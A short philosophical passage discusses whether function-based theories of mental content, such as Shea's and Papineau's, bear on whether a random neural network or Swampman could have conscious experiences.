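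If functions from recent feedback were enough for consciousness, the random network might begin to have experiences as it was used. Shea doesn't draw this conclusion, because he deliberately leaves consciousness out of his theory. Papineau thinks that conscious states represent things, but not because they are conscious, and that the same experiences could have represented something else or nothing at all. On that view, Swampman could feel the pain in his toe even if none of his states were about anything, and a network's lack of a functional history would be no evidence that it lacked experience.
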